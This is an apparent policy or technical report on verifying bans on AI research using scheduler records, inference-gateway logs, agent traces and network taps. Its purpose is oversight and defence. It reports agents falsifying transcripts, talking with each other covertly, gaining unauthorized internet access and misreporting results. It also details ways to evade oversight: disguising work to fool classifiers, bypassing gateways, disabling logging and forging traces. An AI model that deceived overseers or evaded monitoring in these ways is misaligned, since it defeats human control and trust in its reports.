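An auditor can't reliably infer from a job's final state whether the experiment succeeded. Canceled jobs used 73.5% of GPU time on that cluster, but some may have been successful experiments, because researchers often set a generous maximum length for a run and stop it by hand once the model stops improving. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but used only 0.3% of GPU time, probably because most failed early.

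*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and much larger set of records from Alibaba, covering 155,410 GPUs over six months of 2025. In that time, 81 departments submitted 14 million jobs. Online inference, which serves users, made up 54.6% of the workload, offline inference 21.6%, training 19.5% and interactive development 3.4%. The records leave out the pretraining of Alibaba's largest models, which normally takes place on separate clusters.

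These categories don't match the ones an AI agreement would need. Alibaba's "offline inference" includes evaluating models and generating data, both of which could count as capabilities research. Alibaba's users also supplied the job types. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, the researchers assigned types afterwards from the submitting division and details such as job names. Both methods are reasonable for engineers running a cluster, but an operator who wanted to hide research could easily choose misleading names.

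### Names that need not match the work

A job name is free text, so Slurm will run the second optimizer job the same way if the agents call it "hardware-test". The service account in the sample record shows that an agent submitted the job, but many agents could share that account, and it doesn't identify the person who set the task.

The container field is also weak evidence. Slurm records only the path to the container, and someone could replace the contents without changing the path. Recording a hash of the contents would reveal a replacement, but it would not distinguish the two jobs in the example. Both use the same container, because the optimizer's code is in a separate file that the script loads after it starts. A verifier would also need a hash of that file, and a copy of the code to find out what it does.

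Labels can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) used the Alibaba records to estimate how much electricity the cluster could save at short notice. About 114,000 of the 36.7 million pod identifiers (0.3%) had conflicting labels for workload type or priority. When Li tried to match the periods when pods ran with separate records of their scheduling delays, only 47.1% of the periods matched, covering 58.8% of GPU-hours. Most of the gap was in the first 108 days, and nearly all the GPU-hours matched after that. Li attributes the change to how complete the data were, not to a change in how Alibaba ran the cluster. A verifier who expected the two sets of records to agree from the start would have had to investigate 41% of the GPU-hours.

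### Many experiments inside one job

A single job can contain any number of experiments. Suppose a company reserves 1,024 GPUs for 30 days as one job called "agent-pool", and its agents divide the GPUs among themselves. The scheduler would record one job of 737,280 GPU-hours, enough for 1,920 experiments the size of the optimizer test. The total would be correct, but the record wouldn't show how many experiments ran or when each began.

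Slurm can record parts of a job separately, as job steps. The two optimizer runs could be two steps of one 64-GPU job, each with its own start, end and exit code. But Slurm creates a step only for work launched through its own command. If the agents start programs directly or use a second scheduler inside the pool, Slurm doesn't record those programs separately.

Operators can save time by running several evaluations in one job. In one test of a model's programming ability at Shanghai AI Laboratory, loading the model and preparing data took 29.5% of the time before the GPU began the actual test. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* suggests combining evaluations so that the model loads only once. The scheduler also records an interactive session as one job, even when a researcher holds a GPU and tries one idea after another. An inference service may answer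 millions of requests from customers and researchers in a single job.

An agreement could limit the size and length of jobs, or require the software that divides up a pool to keep a similar record. A 24-hour limit would split the month-long pool into 30 log entries, but each could still contain 64 optimizer experiments. Recording how the pool is divided would be more informative, but the verifier would have to check another piece of the operator's software.

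### Work that bypasses the scheduler

Slurm's accounting covers only jobs launched through Slurm. An administrator who can log in to a server could start a training run directly and leave no job record. Operators can block such logins for ordinary users, but administrators usually need them for repairs.

An administrator can also take servers out of service, and Slurm records the time, the stated reason and the user responsible. To hide the optimizer experiment, the operator could mark the eight servers as under repair for six hours and run it on them without using Slurm. Slurm's recorded hours for work, idle time and repairs would still add up to the total, so only outside evidence, such as the servers' power readings, could expose this.

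A company may also have clusters that use other schedulers or no scheduler at all. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, served its models to users from a separate cluster, so the published records contain no serving jobs. A verifier therefore needs an inventory of all the company's accelerators before treating one scheduler's total as the company's total.

### Changing the record afterwards

The operator's staff normally administer the scheduler, its database and any key that signs the records. They can therefore falsify the log at all five points of control. Some changes don't even require special software, because Slurm's own management command makes them:

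- A user can edit the comment on their own finished job. An operator might use this field to link the job to the agent that launched it, so the link could change later.
- An administrator can overwrite the resources of a finished job. SchedMD warns that this permanently erases the original value. Changing 32 GPUs to one would reduce a job from 192 GPU-hours to six.
- After a fault, the database may still list a job as running when the controller no longer has it. The repair command marks such a job as completed and normally sets its end time to its start time, which leaves a running time of zero.

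The repair command is useful after a real crash, but an operator could get the same result by staging a crash. Slurm keeps a list of changes to its accounting data, but it stores that list in the same database, which an administrator can edit directly.

Commitments would make later editing much harder, especially if the scheduler sent one at the start of each job and another at the end. A cloud provider that ran the scheduler for its customer would also keep the developer from editing the database. In either case, the names could still be false when first recorded.

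### Which fields a verifier could confirm

A verifier could check some of the scheduler's fields against records from devices lower in the stack, if the operator doesn't also control those records.

| Field | Possible confirmation | What still depends on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and number of GPUs | Hardware inventory, power draw and chip activity | Little, if the readings are trustworthy |
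| Start and end | Times when power draw rises and falls | Which of several successive programs was running |
| Grouping of servers into one job | Network traffic between them | Whether the job contained one experiment or several |
| Exit state | The time when activity stopped | Why it stopped |
| Container and command | Hashes or a signed certificate from the server | What the code was for |
| User | Login records, which the operator usually keeps too | Who set the task |
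| Project and job name | None from the hardware | Nearly everything |

If the operator changed the second optimizer job's record from 32 GPUs to one, power readings from the job's four servers would contradict the new figure. If the agents instead submitted both jobs under the project "safety-research", the recorded servers, times and GPU-hours would all be correct, so no power reading would contradict the record.

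## Logging model calls at the inference gateway

To disguise the optimizer experiment, an operator who labels it "safety-research" in the job scheduler must also hide the agents' calls to a trained model, because the agents discussed the optimizer in plain words. The inference gateway handles the full text of each call, but its administrator decides how much to store. The caller's key and a token count are enough for billing, but a verifier also needs the text to learn what the research was about.

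### One logged call

Suppose one of the agents called a model two minutes before the training runs began. The table uses invented values to show what a gateway that keeps everything could store about that call.

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December, 21:58:12 to 21:58:39 | The gateway's clock |
| Caller | svc-agents-07 | The key sent with the call |
| Session | opt-study-3 | The agent's software |
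| Model version | research-14, with a hash of its weights | The server that ran the model |
| Prompt | The task, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool use | The agent's software |
| Reasoning text | A comparison of AdamW with "cand3", which keeps one running average per weight | The model |
| Reply | "Both scripts pass the short test. Submitting the runs." | The model |
| Tool request | Run "sbatch train.sh cand3" | The model |
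| Tokens | 46,210 in, 1,320 out | The server that ran the model |

Reasoning text is the working a model writes out before its reply. A company that sells access to a model may send customers only a summary of this text, so a customer's own log would lack the original.

A model can't run a program itself. It writes a request, which the agent's software carries out. The log therefore proves that the model wrote a request to submit the job, but not that the job ran. The scheduler recorded the same command with a start time of 22:00, so a verifier with both logs could connect the conversation to the 32 GPUs that tested the new optimizer.

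A single call may reveal little about a long project. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that checking individual actions is no longer enough to track what a model is trying to do when it works alone for hours, days or weeks. So a verifier would have to group the calls into sessions. The agent's software supplies the session label, which could be wrong. But agent software commonly resends the whole conversation with every call, so each prompt contains the previous one, and the verifier can check the label against the prompts.

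### Why an agent's decisions appear here

An agent is a model run by ordinary software, and its choices, such as which optimizer to try or how to interpret a failed run, come from the model as text. A complete gateway log would include every choice the model wrote down, even about ideas the agents dropped before using any training chips. It would miss only what the model worked out without visible text.

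Human researchers can invent an optimizer in conversation and leave no log. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time an international agreement takes effect. It adds that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than intensively monitoring people. But AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, so this advantage applies only to models whose calls the verifier can log.

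### How leading laboratories review internal calls

According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, some AI companies already use separate models to review transcripts of their internal agents' work after the fact, and people examine whatever those models flag.

IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's monitoring system had covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in its first five months, and that the latest version reviewed each session within 30 minutes of completion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed that the company had not monitored all the inference and training runs in which models used tools. OpenAI then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on its more capable models. For its most closely guarded model at the time, Astra, it required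 monitoring for every use with tools.

Small classifiers in OpenAI's new monitoring system inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, which read the tool actions and any available reasoning. Serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. The company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out.

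Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports similar gaps. The company had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. In August 2026 it extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its leading models.

Stored transcripts are useful even if nobody reads them at first. Anthropic searched about 481 million of them to find four evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One took place in January, but the company did not discover it until August. A verifier could search an old log in the same way, although by then the operator would have had months to use the results of any forbidden research.

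*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an earlier post by a former OpenAI employee, asked companies to log all internal use of their frontier models. The 2026 disclosures suggest that the two companies are now close to doing this. Their systems look for models that steal data, sabotage work or escape their test environments, which is a different purpose from verification, and they rely on the company's engineers to run the monitoring honestly. Getting the reviewing models to search for forbidden research would mostly require new instructions, but removing the need to trust the engineers would be much harder.

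### Stopping a job by refusing its calls

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards from training to public release. They include a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces the system, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

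1. Control Room tracks the research jobs that use a model, including reinforcement learning, evaluations, agents' work and data processing.
2. If the monitoring system finds a problem that warrants a stop, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission.
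4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the engine refuses the request.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the servers temporarily store permissions. An agent that generates 100 tokens a second could write another 3,500 in that time. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

If Control Room fails or someone disables or tampers with it, the engine rejects all requests until the service returns. A job without permission gets no output, so the system resembles a reference monitor more than an ordinary log does. An agreement could extend this design so that the system grants permission only after the verifier has received a record of the job. The operator could then no longer claim that missing records were an accident.

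OpenAI says Control Room connects every research inference workload. According to 凤凰网, the automatic refusal covers all research jobs that use frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on separate systems, so a researcher who used the public product would leave a record elsewhere.

Control Room's check happens when a job requests output from a model. If OpenAI ran the optimizer experiment and used this check to stop the agents, the two training runs could continue on their 64 GPUs because they don't request model output. Someone would have to cancel them through the scheduler.

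### Screening calls for restricted research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes checking compliance with a ban on particular research by running classifiers over the content of every inference workload, including prompts, tool use and outputs. To protect trade secrets and privacy, software would read this content by default, and a person would see only the cases that needed human review.

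A classifier would probably flag the sample call easily, since the model compares a new optimizer with AdamW. But the paper warns that users or models could disguise the work, much as people use jailbreaks to get past existing safeguards. The operator could tell its agents to call the optimizer a "solver", or split the problem across sessions that each look like routine mathematics. A company that runs the classifier itself could also test these disguises against it until they worked.

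The paper's other main concern is coverage. Inference needs relatively few chips, so the method gives high confidence only if nearly every relevant cluster is monitored and has the classifier. Otherwise the operator could plan the research on one unmonitored server and send the monitored gateway only harmless requests for code.

### Work that never reaches the gateway

The most direct way to bypass a gateway is to run another copy of the model. An engineer with access to the weights can load them on a spare server and let agents call it directly. Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with several hundred billion weights at one byte each. The scheduler might record a job on that server, but the gateway would not log the agents' calls to it.

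Many ordinary jobs also bypass the gateway because it would slow them down. An evaluation or a batch job that generates training data often loads the weights itself and processes thousands of prompts at once. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the weights, so the training software usually sends them to its own inference servers to produce the rollouts. These jobs can be very large. In *It's All Training*, generating text took most of the recorded GPU-hours. An AI company that logged only at its gateway could therefore miss much of its research inference without intending to cheat.

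Moving the log from the gateway to the inference engine would cover more of this work. Control Room's permission check is in the engine, which may be why the check can cover rollouts and data processing. But the operator would have to use the approved engine in every job, and an engineer could write a simple replacement to evade the log.

Agents may also call another company's model. If those calls go through the operator's gateway, the gateway can log them like any others. An agent with its own key and an internet connection can skip the gateway. Anthropic's computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default, which makes such calls harder from inside a cluster, but a researcher could still use the other company's website on a laptop.

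Training code can run without calling a trained model, so the gateway's log would omit both optimizer runs. If a human researcher had written the code without AI help, the log would contain no record of the experiment.

### How large the log would be

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each makes 1,000 calls a day. An average call adds 1,000 tokens of new instructions and tool results to the conversation, and the model generates another 1,000. The new text amounts to

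10,000 × 1,000 × 2,000 = 2 × 10^10 tokens a day.

At about four bytes per token, that is 80 gigabytes a day, or 29 terabytes a year. A few hard drives would hold it.

A gateway that saved every prompt in full would need much more space, because prompts repeat earlier parts of a conversation. With an average prompt of 50,000 tokens, the log would grow by about 2 terabytes a day, or 745 terabytes a year. That is still small for an AI data center, and storing each repeated passage only once would remove most of it.

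Reading the log is more expensive than storing it. Twenty billion tokens are roughly 15 billion English words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through 120,000 words a day, so the company would need 125,000 readers to keep up. Automated review is therefore the only realistic choice. If the agents' model ran on 5,000 GPUs and review took 20% as much compute, as OpenAI estimates for its own system, review would need the equivalent of another 1,000 GPUs.

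The number of false alarms depends on whether the classifier judges individual calls or whole sessions. At an error rate of one in 10,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day if it judged calls. If it judged sessions, it would raise about ten, assuming each agent completed ten sessions a day.

### Who could falsify the log

The table applies the five-point test to a gateway that the operator's engineers run and to one at another company that owns and hosts the model.

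| Point | The operator's own gateway | A gateway at the company that hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The operator writes the agents' instructions and can disguise the topic | The same |
| Collecting software | The operator can exempt a key from logging | The host controls it |
| Path | The operator can send calls straight to the model's servers | The host controls it once a call arrives |
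| Store | The operator can delete a session | The host controls it |
| Signing key | The operator holds it | The host holds it |

A configuration flag can be enough to exempt traffic from a log. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could later search them for what it had missed. Nothing suggests that it set the flag to deceive anyone, but an operator who wanted to hide an experiment could use the same kind of setting and also delete the transcripts.

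An operator who deleted a single call from an otherwise complete log would risk detection, because the next prompt in the session repeats the conversation, including the deleted call. To hide the deletion, the operator would have to rewrite every later prompt in the session or remove the whole session. Regular commitments to the log would leave little time for either, and a fingerprint of the same traffic taken outside the gateway could reveal that a session was missing.

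A sandbox can force agents to send all their model calls through the gateway. Anthropic now asks outside organizations that run cybersecurity evaluations of its models to block internet access by default, allow only a connection to the model's interface, and store the access keys outside the sandbox. An agent in such a sandbox can't get output from a different model unless it escapes, but the operator who builds the sandbox can still open a second connection.

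An operator that buys access to a model from a separate company also can't run a hidden copy of it, because the operator never has the weights. But a leading AI company has strong reasons not to send its research plans to a competitor. The host may also have agreed not to store the text of the calls, in which case its log could show how many calls were made and when, but not what they were about.

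An independent firm could instead run the gateway in front of the operator's own models. The firm would control the logging software, the log storage and the signing key, and sealed hardware could prevent its staff from reading the text of the calls. But the operator would still have the weights and could run copies of the model that bypass the gateway. To detect this, the verifier would need an inventory of the accelerators and a record of which weights each one loaded.

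## Logging what research agents do at the orchestration layer

The inference gateway can record an agent's request to start a training run, and the job scheduler can record that the run took place. The orchestration layer can record how both fit into a research project, because it gives the agents their tasks, carries out their tool requests and returns the results. It can also log some calls that the gateway misses, such as those made directly to a spare copy of the model, because the orchestration software still sends each prompt and receives each reply.

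### What the orchestration layer adds

Much of the text that agents produce also passes through the gateway, but logs at the orchestration layer can also show how the work was structured: who set the goal, which agent delegated part of the task to another, and which tool call produced a particular result. They can include steps that involve no model, such as a manager's approval or a program that starts on a timer.

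*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, lists information that ordinary software traces don't fully capture, including the claims agents generate, their reasons for calling a tool, the items they keep in memory and the messages they send one another. A verifier needs the reasons and claims to connect a hypothesis to an experiment and a conclusion. In the optimizer experiment, the hypothesis is that one running average per weight is enough, and the conclusion is whether the new method saved computation. The scheduler records only the two training runs that connect them.

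The software has to save this information while the agents work. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can, in general, faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasoning from its computational state. A copy of the agents' files made the next morning would contain both training scripts, but it might not show why the agents rejected two earlier ideas.

### The optimizer experiment as a trace

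Engineers usually record an agent's work as a trace, a tree of timed steps called spans. Each span has a name, a start time, an end time, descriptive fields and the identifier of the span that started it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, has published formats for AI agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines "invoke_agent", the span for giving an agent a task. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls ("chat") and tool use ("execute_tool").

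The table shows how a full trace of the optimizer experiment might look, with invented values. The numbering shows which step started which.

| Step | Span | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoke_agent lead | 21:40–04:20 | Goal: find an optimizer that needs less computation than AdamW |
| 1.1 | chat research-14 | 21:40 | Plan: compare AdamW with "cand3" on one small model |
| 1.2 | invoke_agent coder | 21:42–21:57 | Task: write and test cand3 |
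| 1.2.1 | execute_tool edit_file | 21:49 | The change to the training code |
| 1.2.2 | execute_tool shell | 21:52–21:56 | Short test of both scripts; both pass |
| 1.3 | invoke_agent runner | 21:57–04:01 | Task: run the comparison |
| 1.3.1 | execute_tool shell | 21:58:10 | "sbatch train.sh adamw"; result: job 730214 |
| 1.3.2 | chat research-14 | 21:58:12 | Decision to submit the second run |
| 1.3.3 | execute_tool shell | 21:58:40 | "sbatch train.sh cand3"; result: job 730215 |
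| 1.4 | invoke_agent analyst | 04:01–04:20 | Task: compare the results |
| 1.4.1 | execute_tool read_file | 04:02 | Final error of both models |
| 1.4.2 | chat research-14 | 04:15 | Conclusion: cand3 matches AdamW with 8% less computation |

A verifier who found job 730215 in the scheduler's log could find the same number in step 1.3.3 and follow the tree back to the goal in step 1. Dean and Larsen's workload database needs this kind of link between a job and the agent that launched it.

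The tree can split into unconnected parts when agents run on different servers. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records each handoff between agents as two spans, one for sending the message and one for receiving it. The message also has to carry the trace's identifier. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a paper on accounting for the costs of agents, describes the standard web header that carries it and notes that the link must survive every boundary between agents and tools. In the five-agent system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes, each agent writes its own log, so following a request requires joining several logs. An operator could also drop the identifier on purpose between the lead agent and the runner. The two training jobs would then look like a separate project with no stated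 goal.

OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, messages and model outputs unless the user asks for them, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording tool arguments and results is also optional. A default trace of the optimizer experiment would therefore keep the names and times in the table but lose nearly everything in the last column, so a verifier would need to require the full text.

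The conventions also allow a hook, a piece of the operator's code that can change content before it enters the trace. A company could use this to remove personal data, but it could also replace "optimizer" with "solver" in every span. According to *The Two-Ledger Model*, the conventions still had the status "Development" in November 2026. An agreement that relied on them would need to name a fixed version.

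Searching a full trace takes care. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere analyze agent logs. In its worked example, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few cases where a model had refused a task but missed refusals that were phrased differently. The paper recommends reading some transcripts by hand before building an automated search. Its example also discards incomplete runs, which is sensible when measuring a model's ability. A verifier should keep those runs, because an operator could stop a forbidden experiment just before the agents wrote their conclusion.

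### Records of an autonomous research system

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, describes a system that keeps unusually detailed records. A coding agent receives a broad instruction to study societal problems with public data. It then chooses its own question, carries out the study and writes a paper. In five consecutive runs, no person gave it any advice about the research. The agent's records include:

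- research plans, which it saves before the experiments that use them
- a timeline of events and of every message from outside
- each claim in the paper, with the evidence for it
- each call to an outside model that critiques the plans, with the request, the response and the cost
- hashes of the files, and a program that regenerates the reported numbers

The records also cover ideas that never became studies. Across the five runs, the agent wrote 77 candidate questions and chose five. It dropped most of the others for reasons such as unavailable data or similar existing work. If a particular kind of research were banned, a list like this could show that agents had considered a forbidden idea even if they never tested it.

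All the local computation ran on one laptop, and the language models were hosted services. A data center's scheduler would therefore have recorded none of the experiments. The data center's gateway could have recorded the agent's model calls, but only if the models ran in that data center.

An AI reviewer from a different company's model family reran every first draft from the records and reproduced the reported numbers. But some drafts described those numbers misleadingly. In one run, the agent wrote a rule in advance for deciding whether an improvement was real. Its control tests then produced changes as large as the supposed improvement, yet the abstract reported the improvement without applying the rule. In another run, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that gave different results. The reviewer found both problems by comparing the drafts with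 the plans and results.

A verifier shouldn't rely on an agent's summary for the same reason. In the optimizer experiment, the analyst might report that cand3 failed even though the error figures showed an 8% saving. An inspector who read only the conclusion would think the agents had learned nothing useful.

The agent's timeline also contained errors. The software automatically condensed long conversations to save space, and in three runs the agent then mistook a message it had already answered for a new one, so it extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. In one of these runs, it noticed the mistake and withdrew the extra entry. Fujimura took all the reported times from records kept by a separate management agent.

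The research agent stored its records in its own directory under version control. Fujimura calls them append-only, but someone with full access to such a directory can normally rewrite its history. The agent also had instructions not to read files from earlier runs, but no access control prevented it from doing so. Both arrangements were reasonable for an experiment with a cooperative agent, but a verifier would need technical enforcement of both restrictions.

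### Tying sessions to a result

A company may run thousands of agent sessions a day, and an inspector needs to know which of them contributed to a particular result. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record for this purpose. Both work for JFrog, a company that sells software for storing and distributing code. Their scheme works as follows:

1. Software attached to the agent's harness logs each session, including the prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and replies.
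2. When the work produces an outcome, such as a change to a company's code, the software signs a statement that names the outcome and a person accountable for it. The statement lists the sessions that contributed, with a SHA-256 hash of each log.
3. A registry stores the logs and the statement.
4. Before the change goes into use, a separate program checks the signature and the hashes. If the statement is missing or doesn't match, the program blocks the change.

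If the company later adds cand3 to its main training code, an inspector could start from that change and retrieve the sessions in which the agents invented and tested it.

According to Kainan and Hershman, the signature shows that an authorized signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the statement lists every relevant session or that its claims are true, and it can't prevent someone from deleting the whole record. The collecting software logs only the sessions that reach it. The paper describes the components but reports no results from using them.

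Attaching the record to a finished product also leaves failed experiments unrecorded. If cand3 had failed, the company would never have added it to the main code, and no statement would exist for the experiment. A rule about research would therefore need a statement for each session or job. The proposed format allows this, because a session log can itself be the outcome that the statement describes. An agreement could then move the check to the job scheduler, which would not start a training run until the session that requested it had a record.

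### Activity outside the trace

A trace can include a command that never ran and omit programs that did. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) distinguishes between what an agent's software reported and what was observed on the machine. Step 1.3.3 of the optimizer trace, like the gateway's log, doesn't prove that the command ran. Even if the command ran, the script could have started other programs or opened files that aren't in the trace.

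The system takes a second record from the operating system, covering the programs that start, the files that change and the network connections that open. It links a command in the trace to a program only if exactly one observed program fits. If several fit, it leaves the command unlinked, since a wrong guess could attribute one agent's actions to another. In tests, the system correctly left commands unlinked when several observed programs fit. However, it could still link a command to the wrong program if the record was incomplete and only that program fit.

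Agents may also exchange information through channels their operator never intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If the trace covers only official messages, an idea that one agent got from another may appear to be its own. The tree of spans would then misrepresent how the work was divided.

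Even official records may leave out some of the agents' reasoning. Dubois and colleagues note that whether a log includes reasoning text depends on the model and the setup. A model might also work out part of a problem without writing it down, or write reasoning that omits what determined its choice. If future models do more of their reasoning without visible text, traces will be less useful for explaining what they did.

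In the optimizer trace, this could reduce step 1.3.2 to a bare request to submit a job. The code for cand3 and the job request would remain, because the tools can't work without them, and so would any instructions one agent had to write for another. But the explanation of why the agents wanted the experiment could disappear. That would matter more for a rule that depends on the purpose of the work than for a ban on optimizer research, where the code may be enough to identify a violation.

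### Two possible falsifiers

At lower layers, the main concern is that the operator could falsify the log. At the orchestration layer, the agent could also falsify it, possibly without the operator's knowledge. The table applies the five-point test to both the operator and the agent.

| Point | How the operator could falsify the log | How the agent could falsify the log |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Give the agents a misleading statement of the goal | Misstate its reasons, actions or results |
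| Collecting software | Exclude a tool or a group of agents | Change the software, if its tools have permission |
| Path | Send the entries elsewhere | Interrupt or imitate the connection, if it can reach it |
| Store | Edit or delete entries | Overwrite the file, if its tools can write to it |
| Signing key | Sign a false log | Sign a false entry, if it can read or use the key |

Every entry in the last column except the first depends on the agent's permissions, which an operator can restrict. Many current agents have too many permissions. According to Pirch and colleagues, most agents keep their log in a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite. They tried to tamper with the logs of four popular agents by sending them messages, as an outsider could, and succeeded with three.

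The agents were general-purpose assistants running on users' own machines. Pirch and colleagues left out managed coding agents, which have tighter controls and are probably closer to what an AI company would use for research. They also counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The result therefore shows that the weakness exists in widely used software, but not how often attacks would succeed against research agents.

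An agent that falsifies its log deceives the operator as well as the verifier. The company might then hand over a commitment to a false record in good faith, and a hash chain would preserve the false entry like any other. Fines and embarrassment can deter a company, but there is no reason to assume they would deter an agent.

An operator could instruct its agents to omit certain experiments from the log, delete the instruction, and blame the agents when an inspector found the gap. An agreement could hold the operator responsible whatever the cause, as with missing records. Honest operators would then have to answer for some behavior they didn't intend, but they would also have a strong reason to restrict what their agents can change.

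### Making the record harder to alter

Most defenses against an agent that falsifies its logs are ordinary computer security. The first is to have a separate program write the log, under an account that the agent's tools can't use. Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the agent's runtime, the trusted software that runs the model and its tools, have permission to write to the log. Kainan and Hershman propose keeping the log store and the signing key out of reach of any tool the agent can call.

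The second defense is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones. An agent could still add a false conclusion at 04:15, but it couldn't erase the plan it had written at 21:40. A reviewer could compare the two to see whether the conclusion fit the plan.

Neither measure helps if the writer simply copies what the agent says. The writer should therefore collect each result from the system that produced it:

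| Fact | Agent's account | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Which job ran, and for how long | The analyst's summary | The job scheduler |
| What code the job used | The coder's description of its change | A copy and hash of the files, taken when the job starts |
| Whether the short test passed | The coder's message | The test program's own output |
| How well each model did | The agents' conclusion | The training program's results, saved before an agent can edit them |

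With these sources, if the agent falsely claimed that cand3 had failed, the log would also contain figures contradicting the claim. The agent could still influence some of the figures, for example by writing a training program that reports the wrong error. A verifier who suspected this could rerun the saved code.

The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, can provide a record of commands run on a server. Pirch and colleagues used it to check whether their attacks had worked, because an agent's later actions could undo the effects. They used eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to follow every additional program and container that the agent started. They describe the overhead as minimal.

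Wong and Chen also tested a collector designed to work on several operating systems. It slowed programs much more than the first collector, increasing the running times of three test workloads by medians of 62% to 409%. It also checked the machine only at intervals, so it could miss programs that started and finished between checks. An operator would probably accept the first kind of monitoring on every research server but not the second.

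These measures offer much less protection against the operator, who normally administers the writer, the storage and the kernel. The operator could run a second copy of its orchestration software with logging switched off. It could also leave logging on and replace the trace of the optimizer experiment with an invented one about testing new servers. The invented trace would need plausible plans, code and results to account for two six-hour jobs on 32 GPUs each.

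People would need hours to write such a trace, but an AI model could probably do it in minutes and adjust the other logs to match. To expose the invented trace, the verifier would need something the operator couldn't rewrite, such as a hash of the real training code from the night of the experiment.

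## Fixing records with network taps and interpreting them later

A network tap could provide that hash, because the training code has to reach the servers over a cable. The tap would hash everything sent over the cable without interpreting it, and the operator would keep the contents. If the verifier asked months later about that night, the operator would have to produce data that matched the hashes. Files offered to support an invented story about testing new servers would not match.

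Two designs from 2026 separate recording from interpretation: the gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and the broader system in Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The recorder runs constantly but only computes hashes, so it can be simple enough to inspect, while more powerful computers examine random samples later. The delay also lets a verifier recheck old records with newer software, so an operator who disguises forbidden work has to fool future programs too.

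### Which cables to tap

A data center's front-end links connect its servers to the outside world and carry prompts, replies, training scripts and commands to the job scheduler. Its back-end links stay inside the building. Some connect servers to storage, and others carry intermediate results between accelerators. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates what it would take to tap each kind of link.

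| Links | What crosses them | Feasible coverage | Cost relative to the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | Text, scripts, commands | All traffic | About 0.01% or less |
| Storage | Datasets, saved models | Probably hashes of all traffic | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between accelerators, optical | Intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |
| Between accelerators, copper | Intermediate results | Unclear without the manufacturer's help | No estimate |

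A tap on the front end has little data to record because text takes up little space. A group of 256 H100s can generate about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token in a typical reply takes up roughly 250 bytes, including the formatting around it, so the group's output comes to about 0.77 gigabits a second. A single back-end cable can carry 400 gigabits a second or more.

Front-end traffic is also easier to interpret. A verifier can read a prompt directly, but can learn little from a table of numbers sent between accelerators without knowing which text the chips were processing. The operator must also keep the traffic's contents, because nobody can interpret a hash without them. Cankaya considers it feasible to store all front-end traffic but not all back-end traffic.

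For inference, the taps could surround a pod of a few hundred accelerators, so the heaviest traffic never crosses a tap. A large training run would need either a wider perimeter, perhaps around the whole cluster, or taps on the back-end links as well.

### A gateway at the boundary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* places its secure gateway device where traffic enters and leaves the data center, just behind the equipment that decrypts incoming traffic. The device therefore hashes readable contents, but unlike an inference gateway, it doesn't interpret requests or choose a model to answer them. If the servers use another layer of encryption inside the data center, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the operator must save the keys to explain the hashes later.

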